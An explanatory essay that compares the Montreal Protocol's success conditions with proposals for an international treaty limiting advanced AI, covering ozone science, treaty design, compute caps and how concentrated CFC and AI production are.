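# Could the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol succeed be met for advanced AI?

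## The ozone treaty, advanced AI and the idea of a success condition

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which governments limit and phase out listed chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every state now belongs to it, production of the original chemicals has almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People who worry about other global dangers often cite it as a model, and some of them now want a similar treaty for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether such a treaty would work for AI depends on why the Montreal Protocol worked, and accounts of that differ more than its reputation would suggest.

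### The ozone layer and what damaged it

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A small amount of it in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. With less ozone, people get more skin cancer and cataracts, and plants and marine life suffer. On 17 October 2026, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measured 105 Dobson units of ozone above the South Pole (NOAA, 2026), which would make a layer about one millimetre thick at surface pressure.

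Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) date from 1928, when chemists were looking for a replacement for the hazardous refrigerants then used in homes. CFCs were stable, and manufacturers came to use them as refrigerants, spray-can propellants, foam-blowing agents and solvents. Halons, closely related compounds that contain bromine, were used to put out fires.

The stability turned out to be the problem. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule down, so it drifts up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and frees its chlorine. In the simplest version of what follows, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, hands it to a loose oxygen atom, and comes out unchanged:

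Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound. Bromine from halons acts in a similar way and does more damage per atom. Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica in spring because a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine and bromine into forms that destroy ozone.

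### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed any depletion, but American shoppers began to turn away from spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFC propellants in most of them. The United States accounted for about a third of the world's production and consumption of CFCs, according to *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a case study from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Industry resisted wider controls.

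International talks went slowly. Experts began drafting a treaty in January 1982 but could not agree on cuts, so they settled for a framework, a treaty that commits its members to cooperate and to negotiate firmer rules later. Governments adopted it in March 1985 as the Vienna Convention. Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a deep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became known as the ozone hole.

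Governments already had a forum when the ozone hole was reported, and a few, including Canada, the United States and the Nordic countries, had pressed for a resolution calling for a follow-on protocol. Formal talks on that protocol opened in December 1986 and finished in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

The treaty's first version was modest, covering only five CFCs and three halons. Industrialised members promised to freeze their production and consumption of both groups, then halve those of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990, the parties (the treaty's member states) agreed to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Developing countries had until 2010. Further amendments followed in 1997, 1999 and 2016. Industry had replaced many CFCs first with HCFCs, which harm ozone much less, and then with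 HFCs, which do not harm it but warm the climate. The 2016 Kigali Amendment cuts HFCs.

The Montreal Protocol began with a partial coalition and became universal only in 2009, twenty-two years after it was signed. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed in September 1987, and there were still only 46 signatories when the treaty took effect in January 1989. China and India stayed out until after the London meeting. The drafters required ratification by states responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption before the treaty could take effect. At the start, then, the treaty needed a coalition that covered most of the problem, which is a much easier condition to meet than agreement among all nations.

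The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, said in November 2026 that parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer's recovery lags far behind the phase-out because the chemicals last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, co-sponsors a scientific assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 edition projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stay in place. The full text of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

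The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a greatest ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). Then an unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere is better evidence. It has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, measured against the level before the hole appeared. Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research, told NOAA that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger had those substances stayed at their peak.

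*Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, which Charles Parker and Paul Young wrote for the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, describes computer simulations of a world in which CFC use keeps growing without any controls. Ultraviolet levels in that world average 4.5 times today's by the later part of this century, and by the century's end the planet is about 2.5°C warmer than it would otherwise be. Of that warming, 1.7°C comes from the CFCs acting as greenhouse gases and 0.8°C from damaged plants absorbing less carbon. These figures probably overstate the treaty's benefit somewhat, since several countries had restricted spray cans before it existed and might have gone further on their own, but the benefit is enormous even after a generous discount.

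The treaty has also had gaps. The parties exempted chemicals used as feedstock (raw material for making other chemicals) because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of production would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that assumption badly wrong. They project that 3.6 per cent will escape over 2024–2100, and the extra emissions could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration.

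### The treaty's machinery

Going by the Stimson Center case study and the treaty's own articles, the main parts are these:

- The parties keep a list of controlled substances, arranged in groups and weighted by how much ozone each one destroys.
- For each group they set a timetable of binding cuts in production and in consumption, which they define as production plus imports minus exports.
- Every party reports its figures each year, and a committee of ten parties reviews them, names the countries that have fallen short and helps them catch up.
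- Parties restrict trade in the chemicals, and in certain goods containing them, with non-parties (states that have not joined), which gave reluctant governments a reason to come in.
- Developing countries take on binding targets with later deadlines, and since the London meeting richer members have paid the added cost of compliance through a Multilateral Fund.
- Independent panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, and they present options without advising on policy.
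- At least every four years the parties review the controls in the light of what the panels have found.

The last of these depends on the treaty's legal distinction between amendments and adjustments. The parties must amend the treaty to add a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. But they can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which binds every party without further ratification. A government that joined in 1989 had therefore agreed in advance to be bound by tighter limits even if it did not vote for them.

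The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries. A decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the fund alone. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023.

All of these arrangements are still in use, with the usual disagreements. The Ozone Secretariat reported that when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over. They failed to agree on better licensing and measures against illegal trade, or on how to run new atmospheric monitoring stations in regions that have few.

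### Some terms from AI

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, and a model can have hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers set these numbers through training. They run huge amounts of data through the model, compare each output with the desired one, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat. Later they have the model attempt tasks and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

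Running a model means putting the finished weights to work. Both training and running consume compute, which is computing work counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A standard approximation for the first and usually largest stage of training is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it takes about 2 × N FLOP for each token, here 1.4 × 10¹¹. So the compute that trained this model once would let it process some 45 trillion tokens afterwards. The formula leaves out the later stages of training, which can be substantial. Many proposed AI rules start from a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

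A trained model is stored as a file of weights. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. Developers have no practical way to recall a published model.

An agent is a model that users have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and set to work on a task over many steps with little supervision. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. These distinctions matter for a treaty because limits on training or running models, and bans on publishing weights or on superintelligence, would each bind different people and need different kinds of checking.

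### What a success condition is, and what one case can show

A success condition is a feature of the ozone case that made agreement or compliance easier, whether it existed beforehand or governments created it through the treaty.

Lists of such features vary with who writes them. For World Ozone Day in 2026, the Ozone Secretariat credited science-based policy, universal participation, strong compliance, dedicated financing and effective partnerships. Parker and Young, explaining why ozone was easier than climate change, pointed to a specific set of chemicals, a small number of companies and the availability of safer replacements. The two lists have almost nothing in common. The Secretariat praised what governments built, while Parker and Young mainly described the circumstances those governments faced, though they also credited the treaty for tightening its targets over time. Both accounts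 may be right, but AI negotiators could copy a fund or an expert panel, not the structure of the chemical industry in 1987. Universal participation, which the Secretariat lists, came only in 2009, so it cannot explain why two dozen states signed in 1987 or why the cuts deepened in 1990.

It helps to ask how much the treaty depended on each condition and where that condition came from. A condition is necessary if the treaty would have failed without it, and merely helpful if it made things faster or cheaper but governments could have managed anyway. Some conditions were facts about chemistry or industry before anyone negotiated, while others, such as the trade limits and the fund, are treaty-created. A condition of either origin can be necessary or merely helpful.

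Whether a condition was necessary also depends on the outcome in question. Governments signed in 1987 without a Multilateral Fund, so the fund was not necessary for signing. But China and India joined only after the parties had promised one, so it may well have been necessary for universal membership. Without those two countries, the phase-out would have left a growing source of ozone-depleting chemicals uncontrolled.

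The single success of the Montreal Protocol proves that states can jointly give up a profitable, useful product to prevent a harm that most of their citizens have not yet felt. It also shows that no feature the ozone case lacked is necessary for a treaty of this kind. Negotiators succeeded without every country on board at the start and without complete scientific proof. That record is evidence against the claim that an AI treaty is hopeless until every state joins or the science is beyond dispute.

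The Montreal Protocol is far weaker evidence that the features it did have were necessary. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a treaty like this one needs few producers to succeed. If it does, every success will have few producers. If having few producers merely helps, perhaps half of all successes would have few anyway. Observing one success with few producers then doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent, which is a real increase but far from proof. A single success with many producers would have reduced the probability to zero. The 50 per cent figure is invented, but this asymmetry does not depend on it.

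We also cannot tell from the success of the ozone case alone how much each of its favourable features contributed, because they were all present at once.

Comparisons within the history of the ozone treaty help a little in showing which conditions mattered. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, came under the same treaty as CFCs, with the same panels and annual meetings. American farmers lobbied hard to keep it, the parties allowed exemptions where a ban would disrupt markets, and the phase-out slipped by years. Good institutions evidently do not cancel out the resistance of determined users who expect to lose money. The creation of the fund is also informative, but the parties changed several other things at London in 1990, so the fund cannot be credited with all the new members. Comparing ozone with climate change is more popular but less useful here, because the two differ in the number of producers,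 the cost of cuts, the substitutes and much else, and nobody can tell which difference explains the different results.

So if AI lacks one of the ozone conditions, that is a reason to doubt that a treaty would succeed, but it does not show that one is impossible. The doubt should be as strong as the independent case that the condition mattered. Even if AI met every ozone condition, a treaty could still fail because of a problem that never arose with refrigerants. Some conditions are easy to miss because they are the absence of such a problem. For example, no government expected CFCs to help it win a war, but this is rarely listed among the reasons the Montreal Protocol succeeded.

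With AI, then, each condition could turn out to be present already, missing but within governments' power to create, or simply missing. The ones to test are:

1. Few producers, so that a small number of companies and states can settle the matter.
2. A clear controlled item, meaning the thing a treaty lists, counts and limits.
3. Compliance that outsiders can measure.
4. Safe substitutes, which do the same job without the property that causes the harm.
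5. Enough scientific agreement about the harm for governments to act on.
6. A low cost of restraint.
7. A leading state that gains by acting even if others do not, with trade rules to draw in the rest.
8. Little military or strategic value in the thing given up.
9. Enough time to correct mistakes, which means harm that builds slowly, damage that can heal, and a warning event: a visible harm, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger is real.

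## What people have meant by a Montreal Protocol for AI

People who bring up the Montreal Protocol in arguments about AI usually have only part of it in mind. Some cite it only as a reminder that governments once gave up a profitable technology together. Others use it to argue for a ban on one kind of AI model, a limit on computing power, or a way of organising negotiations. Each of these depends on different conditions, so a fact about AI that makes one proposal unworkable can leave another workable.

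### An argument against inevitability

Tristan Harris used the phrase itself in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention released on 11 September 2025 by the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit. Harris and co-host Aza Raskin were interviewing Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to help find the cause of the ozone hole.

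Harris's version was loose, with no list of things to ban and no quantity to cap. Private companies in many countries are building AI at great speed, they share little information, and there is no agreed vocabulary for the risks. Harris pictured governments holding these companies to common standards, with experts sharing technical assessments as the ozone panels do. The main purpose was to attack the belief that the AI race cannot be stopped. Harris argued that if every company and government had believed the same about CFCs, nobody would have looked for another path. The Center repeated the point in its newsletter, *From Ozone to AI*, calling inevitability one of the most dangerous myths about the future.

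The Montreal Protocol is a fair counterexample to the belief that nobody can stop a profitable technology, but the Center for Humane Technology exaggerates its history. It describes representatives of 198 nations signing in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. In fact, only a small group of countries signed at first, which is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI.

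The hosts also concluded that people can act on a danger before it hurts them. The ozone history only partly supports this. American shoppers gave up spray cans when the danger was still a hypothesis, but governments signed the treaty only after scientists had measured a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica.

Solomon was more doubtful than the hosts about the comparison with AI, while disclaiming any expertise in it. Solomon said the ozone problem was personal, because people feared skin cancer; perceptible, because anyone could see on a graph that Antarctic ozone had fallen by half; and practical, because other chemicals could do the same job. Public demand came before government action. When Americans stopped buying spray cans, US companies lost sales, and European rivals whose customers kept buying gained an advantage. That gave the American government a reason to seek an international agreement,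 and Solomon was not sure that anything would have happened without it. AI has no equivalent yet. Solomon said AI is so new that people have little to compare it with, and that they would have to get much more involved before governments acted.

Solomon's other reservation was about money. CFCs were not profitable enough for the chemical companies to keep fighting to protect them, and the companies' engineers liked inventing new products anyway. AI companies hope to make enormous sums and, Solomon thought, would not see restraint as a chance to sell something else. When Harris returned to the danger of treating AI as inevitable, Solomon answered that this concern partly reflected Harris's own values. Other people may welcome any new technology, and nobody can make them fear it, whereas the public of the 1970s and 1980s already cared about the environment.

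*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence against the reservation about public demand, citing surveys in which the public is wary of advanced AI and supports efforts to reduce its risks. But telling a pollster that AI is worrying takes little effort, whereas the people who gave up spray cans changed what they bought, and the companies noticed the lost sales. The reservation about money looks harder to answer, since public opinion can change within a year or two, while the expected profits from AI give its developers a lasting reason to resist.

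Raskin also suggested that China might move first, although Americans who worry about AI tend to assume that the United States must. If governments became convinced that more powerful AI was uncontrollable, China might ban it at home, and other countries could then agree on the same red lines with less fear of falling behind. Raskin did not know how believable this was, but found it more believable than the alternatives. Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives a reason to doubt that other countries would follow China. Middle powers depend on American chips and models, and Washington would be suspicious of any country that followed a Chinese-led process. The ozone case also gives Raskin's suggestion little support. The United States pushed for that treaty as a major producer of CFCs, so its own cuts mattered and other governments could not ignore it.

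### A ban on one kind of model

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (October 2023), cites the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent for a far more drastic plan, in which a single international institution would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can.

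Member states would enforce this through compute. They would order cloud-computing companies, whose machines most AI developers rent, to block any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about six times that much. Members would also deny advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would stay legal everywhere. The institution would share its scientific results with all members, which would give poorer countries a reason to join, much as the Multilateral Fund did.

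The world moved from CFCs to safer HFCs, and Hausenloy and colleagues hope for a similar move from today's opaque models to designs whose limits researchers can establish in advance. They concede that they lack substantial evidence for such designs, and that safer designs would probably be less capable and less attractive to buyers. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the condition that safe substitutes exist. The ozone history is also less simple than they suggest, since the protocol later had to be amended to cover HFCs.

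The ozone treaty offers no precedent for MAGIC's monopoly. Its members cut production on a shared timetable, each in its own factories, and never gave one international plant the sole right to make CFCs. Under MAGIC, the United States and China would have to give up their own frontier developers and trust a joint laboratory with what might be the most powerful technology in existence. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility, but they do sketch a plausible beginning, much like the ozone treaty's, in which the United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced development impose national moratoria and then turn these into a treaty.

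Some advocates of a ban model its terms on treaties other than the Montreal Protocol. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty, follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in leaving the details of inspection to separate agreements.

### A cap on something countable

In *The Architecture of the Threshold*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, Alex Baxter drew the narrower lesson that a treaty of this kind needs something physical to control. For ozone it was the measured production of CFCs, and for AI it would be high-end computing hardware, which is expensive, hard to make and comes from a few places. The treaty would set a verifiable ceiling on the size of training runs, so that no developer could race towards superintelligence while the others held back.

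*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how states might coordinate if they tried to cool the planet with reflective particles, supports Baxter's reading of the ozone case. It attributes much of the treaty's success to the decision to regulate production and consumption, which governments could measure directly. They could have argued endlessly over who was responsible for the thickness of the ozone layer.

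A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it and in whatever year, but a given amount of compute trains a better model each time developers find a more efficient method. A fixed cap on compute would therefore allow more capable models over time. Hausenloy and colleagues saw this problem in their own threshold and proposed lowering it over time. The ozone treaty's members also tightened their limits, but they did so because they wanted deeper cuts, whereas an AI cap would have to keep falling just to hold the danger constant.

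Baxter also warns that states might hide computing clusters or refuse to join the plan, and that if capabilities start to rise over weeks or months instead of decades, the rules may arrive after the systems they were meant to prevent. Baxter takes seriously the possibility that delay could itself do harm, if superintelligence could cure diseases or end scarcity.

Josephine Schwab, who leads research at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce, agrees with Baxter that measurement mattered but would measure AI capabilities instead. Replying to a reader of an essay Schwab had written on what AI governance could learn from climate policy, Schwab said that ozone scientists gave policymakers specific indicators to act on, and that the AI equivalent would be capability thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, already evaluates some models before release.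 Governments could make particular results legally binding, so that a developer could not deploy a model that exceeded a threshold. Schwab admits that the speed of AI development makes such thresholds hard to set.

Capability is a closer measure than compute of the dangers people fear, but a developer can test a model only once it exists. Hausenloy and colleagues chose a compute limit for this reason, fearing that a model could become dangerous while still in training. A government worried mostly about misuse by the public could accept Schwab's test at release, but one worried about theft of the weights, or about losing control of a model inside the laboratory, would need a limit that applied earlier.

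Schwab also wants an AI agreement to penalize countries that leave. Schwab argues that the Paris climate agreement failed partly because countries could leave without penalty, whereas the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries outside it. An AI treaty could make access to markets, or protection from legal liability, depend on membership. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no state has ever used the ozone treaty's withdrawal clause. This fits Schwab's argument but doesn't prove it, because once industry had switched to other chemicals, a government had very little to gain by leaving, with or without trade restrictions.

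Schwab's last piece of advice is to use the trust and access that climate groups have spent decades earning in parliaments. Schwab thinks AI proposals would advance faster that way than through new channels. A story Solomon told on Your Undivided Attention partly supports this. Solomon had expected the US Senate never to ratify the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, which needed a two-thirds majority, but the Senate ratified it in 2022 after established environmental groups pressed for it. Manufacturers were pressing for it too, however, and the AI industry would have to change its mind before a similar alliance could form behind a cap on training.

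### Ways of organising the talks

Some proposals borrow their procedure from the ozone case, or happen to share it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, want states to begin with a framework convention on AI that sets shared aims and principles and establishes a regular conference of the parties. States would then make binding commitments in separate protocols, which they could negotiate and sign one at a time, so a dispute over one subject need not delay the others.

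The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks and sort AI systems into four tiers:

1. Systems with negligible risk to global safety would face no common restrictions.
2. Systems with manageable risk would need a licence under global standards, perhaps with outside safety tests and protection against theft of the weights.
3. Systems with tolerable risk could exist only inside a joint international laboratory.
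4. Systems with unacceptable risk would be off limits to everyone until better safety methods arrived.

A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, though Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that it should eventually apply to all.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues never mention the Montreal Protocol. Their examples of framework conventions are the UN treaties on climate change and organised crime. But governments used the same two-step design for ozone, with the Vienna Convention first and the protocol after it, so the ozone and climate treaties are both fair tests of the design. The climate convention has produced far weaker results, so the order of negotiation cannot be what made the ozone treaty succeed, though it helped that governments already had a forum.

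It was also slow, taking seven years from the first drafting sessions to a protocol in force. Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought it possible that AI systems posing global risks could appear within a few years, so they wanted the convention and the first protocol as soon as possible. That would give up most of the time that the two-step approach allowed the ozone negotiators.

The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and several others signed in September 2024. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed at the time that the treaty had no proper enforcement regime. Each member may also decide how to apply it to private companies, which build most frontier models.

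Chatham House, the London think tank, proposes saving time by drafting an AI treaty before governments are ready to sign one. It recommends settling the obligations and wording in advance, while leaving the details adjustable to whatever crisis prompts action. American officials had a full draft of the HFC amendment years before governments reached agreement at Kigali in 2016, so the text was ready when the politics shifted. Preparing a draft for AI would take little effort and is probably sensible. But the Kigali negotiators had much more than a draft, because they were amending a treaty whose members, fund and expert panels were already in place.

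Scope is also a procedural choice. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success partly to its clearly defined scope. The memo, written for the Paris summit of February 2025, argues that the international AI summits should keep their core work on the most advanced systems, with a separate track for wider public benefits. The French hosts had added subjects such as culture and the future of work. The memo does not call for an AI treaty. Ann Dale, in a case study of the Montreal Protocol, also considers it critical that governments regulated only one segment of the chemical industry.

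The 1987 text named eight chemicals, which are the same substances today. Velasco and colleagues define advanced AI as systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available, so the boundary moves with every release. Diplomats can use that definition to keep an agenda narrow, but anyone drafting a legal limit would need a more stable one.

### The objection that ozone was easy

On World Ozone Day in 2024, Tom Dlal posted a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum praising the Montreal Protocol as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that ozone had been an exceptionally easy problem, because a few companies made the chemicals in a small number of plants and replacing them was simple. The commenter argued that the treaty's success is therefore a poor reason for hope about AI, climate or biosecurity.

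A commenter in the thread agreed with some of this but noted that governments still had to reach a joint decision. The commenter added that frontier AI was also concentrated in a handful of laboratories, all then in one country, and that pausing them for a while would not be especially hard if the political will existed.

The reply answers only part of the objection. It deals with concentration but not with easy substitution, which also made the ozone problem easier to solve. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that works on science and diplomacy, similarly credits clear stakes, accessible substitutes and few parties to the dispute. Among environmental problems, GESDA thinks Montreal's lessons could apply most directly to PFAS, another family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

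Still, "easy" is partly a judgement made in hindsight. Solomon calls it an urban myth that the chemical companies had replacements ready, and says that they searched in earnest only under pressure. Solomon's book also describes how the US Clean Air Act of 1970 required car manufacturers to cut several exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent. They protested that this was impossible, then managed it a little late. An industry's claim that a change is impossible is therefore poor evidence that it is. But a solution turned out to exist in both cases, and neither shows that one exists for AI. A weaker form of the objection survives, which is that the ozone treaty should raise confidence in an AI treaty only to the extent that AI shares the features that made ozone manageable.

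### The argument in premises

Combining the uses of the ozone case described above gives a longer argument than any of their proponents has made. Nine of its premises cover one success condition each, and a tenth connects them to the conclusion. In this argument, a treaty's success would require enough states to join and comply to prevent most of the harm.

Multiplying the probabilities of the nine conditions is the right way to judge the argument only if the conditions are independent and a treaty needs all of them. At 80 per cent each, the chance of all nine holding would be about 13 per cent, but both assumptions are doubtful. A state that sees no military use for a system will usually lose less by giving it up, so those two conditions tend to hold or fail together. And, as explained earlier, we cannot tell from the ozone case alone that any of the nine was necessary.

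1. A small number of companies and states control the development of frontier AI, so an agreement among them would cover most of the problem.
2. Governments can define what they are limiting precisely enough to list it and count it.
3. Outsiders can measure whether states and developers are complying.
4. Safer AI systems can do most of the useful work of the dangerous ones.
5. Scientists agree enough about the danger for governments to act on it.
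6. Restraint costs little enough that states and developers will accept it, or that others can compensate them.
7. At least one leading state would gain from limiting its own AI even if others did not, and could use trade rules to bring them in.
8. States would give up little military or strategic advantage by accepting the limits.
9. The harm would build slowly enough, remain reversible for long enough, and give a clear enough warning for governments to correct their mistakes.
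10. If a technology meets these conditions, or enough of the important ones, a treaty to limit it can succeed.

Therefore, a treaty to limit advanced AI could succeed.

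## How few producers there were, and how few there are in AI

Probably close to twenty companies were making CFCs, though Susan Solomon recalled on *Your Undivided Attention* that there were maybe a dozen, in the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia. *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compiled from the figures it could collect for a 1986 workshop, attributes probably more than 80 per cent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main kinds, to 21 manufacturers. Some of those 21 belonged together, since the list of reporting companies in UNEP (1982) has separate entries for DuPont and its Canadian company. But the Soviet Union had stopped reporting in the 1970s, and nobody had reliable figures for China.

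DuPont, the American chemical company, was by far the largest producer. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, 1986) put its share at 20 to 25 per cent of world output. The lower end of that range looks more likely. DuPont's American plants made about 166,000 tonnes in 1986, according to the production allowances that US regulators later based on that year's output. That was roughly 15 per cent of world use, which was about 1.14 million tons. To bring DuPont's share to 25 per cent, its foreign subsidiaries would have had to make about another 120,000 tonnes.

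According to industry estimates that a British minister gave Parliament, the European Community produced 440,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, the United States 300,000 and all other countries 290,000 (Hansard, 1987). Japan was probably the third-largest producer. Seven of the Community's member states made CFCs, but the Community negotiated as one party, so two parties accounted for about 70 per cent of the world's production.

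### What fewness did for the ozone negotiators

There were so few producers that one company could alter the politics by changing its position. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how DuPont broke the industry's united front in 1986 by supporting international limits. European producers were suspicious but came to accept a cap that left some room for growth. Falkner thinks the industries that used CFCs, which ranged from large electronics companies to small refrigeration workshops, were too varied to act together in the same way.

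The small number of producers also determined where governments put the controls. According to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), less than 2 per cent of the chemicals escaped during production. Nearly all the rest escaped during use, testing or disposal, in places too scattered to monitor, so the negotiators regulated production and trade instead.

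Even with only a few plants, output was hard to count. UNEP sent out more than 170 requests for data before the workshop and got 18 replies. The British minister had no figure for Britain alone, perhaps because companies are more secretive when there are few of them. If a country has two producers, each can work out the other's output by subtracting its own from the national total.

The producers were also well placed to sell the replacements for CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) point out in *There's Money in the Air* that the two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, whereas the industry expected the replacements to sell at five to ten times the price and face less competition. Thirteen producers pooled their safety testing of the new chemicals. The market at stake was worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge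 to Chemical Industry*, and DuPont dominated it. A company with a large share of the old market and a large research budget could expect a large share of the new one. Small producers had less reason to expect this, and an industry made up entirely of them would probably have fought regulation much longer.

### The layers of the AI industry

No single group of AI producers corresponds to the CFC makers, because a frontier model depends on a long chain of suppliers and the number of companies differs at each stage.

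| Layer | What it supplies | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller |
| Fabrication | Chips made with the most advanced processes | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US) behind |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
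| Chip design | The designs that fabricators turn into AI chips | Nvidia (US), followed by Google, AMD and Amazon (US); Huawei (China) |
| Large data centres | Sites that house AI chips by the tens of thousands or more | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (US); Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (China) |
| Frontier models | The trained models themselves | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, followed by SpaceX's xAI and Meta; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (China) |

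The AI supply chain is narrowest at the top, where the Dutch company ASML has no competitor. It is only slightly wider at the bottom, where the serious developers of frontier models number about the same as the dozen CFC makers Solomon counts. Most of these developers are in the United States and China.

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of market concentration, adds up the squares of the producers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, which suits this question because a treaty depends far more on one producer with half the market than on five with a tenth each.

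For CFCs in the United States, the shares can come straight from the regulators' figures in eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*. Adding up the five CFCs in the original treaty gives DuPont 165.6 million kilograms, Allied-Signal 82.1 million, Elf Atochem 52.9 million and Laroche 28.2 million, a total of 328.8 million. The percentage shares are then 50.4, 25.0, 16.1 and 8.6, so

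50.4² + 25.0² + 16.1² + 8.6² ≈ 3,500

The regulators listed the plants under later owners. The French firm behind Elf Atochem entered the American market in the late 1980s by buying smaller producers, so the true 1986 figure would be a little lower. The world market was much less concentrated. If DuPont had 25 per cent of it and eleven other firms split the rest equally, the index would be about 1,140. An uneven split would raise the index, but not above 2,500 as long as DuPont was the largest producer.

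For AI, the best comparison is by country, since countries sign treaties. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites 2025 estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, in which the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. That leaves 10 per cent for everyone else, which would add at most another 100 points to the index even if it all belonged to one country:

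AI clusters: 75² + 15² = 5,850, and at most 5,950
CFC production: 42.7² + 29.1² ≈ 2,700, and at most 3,500

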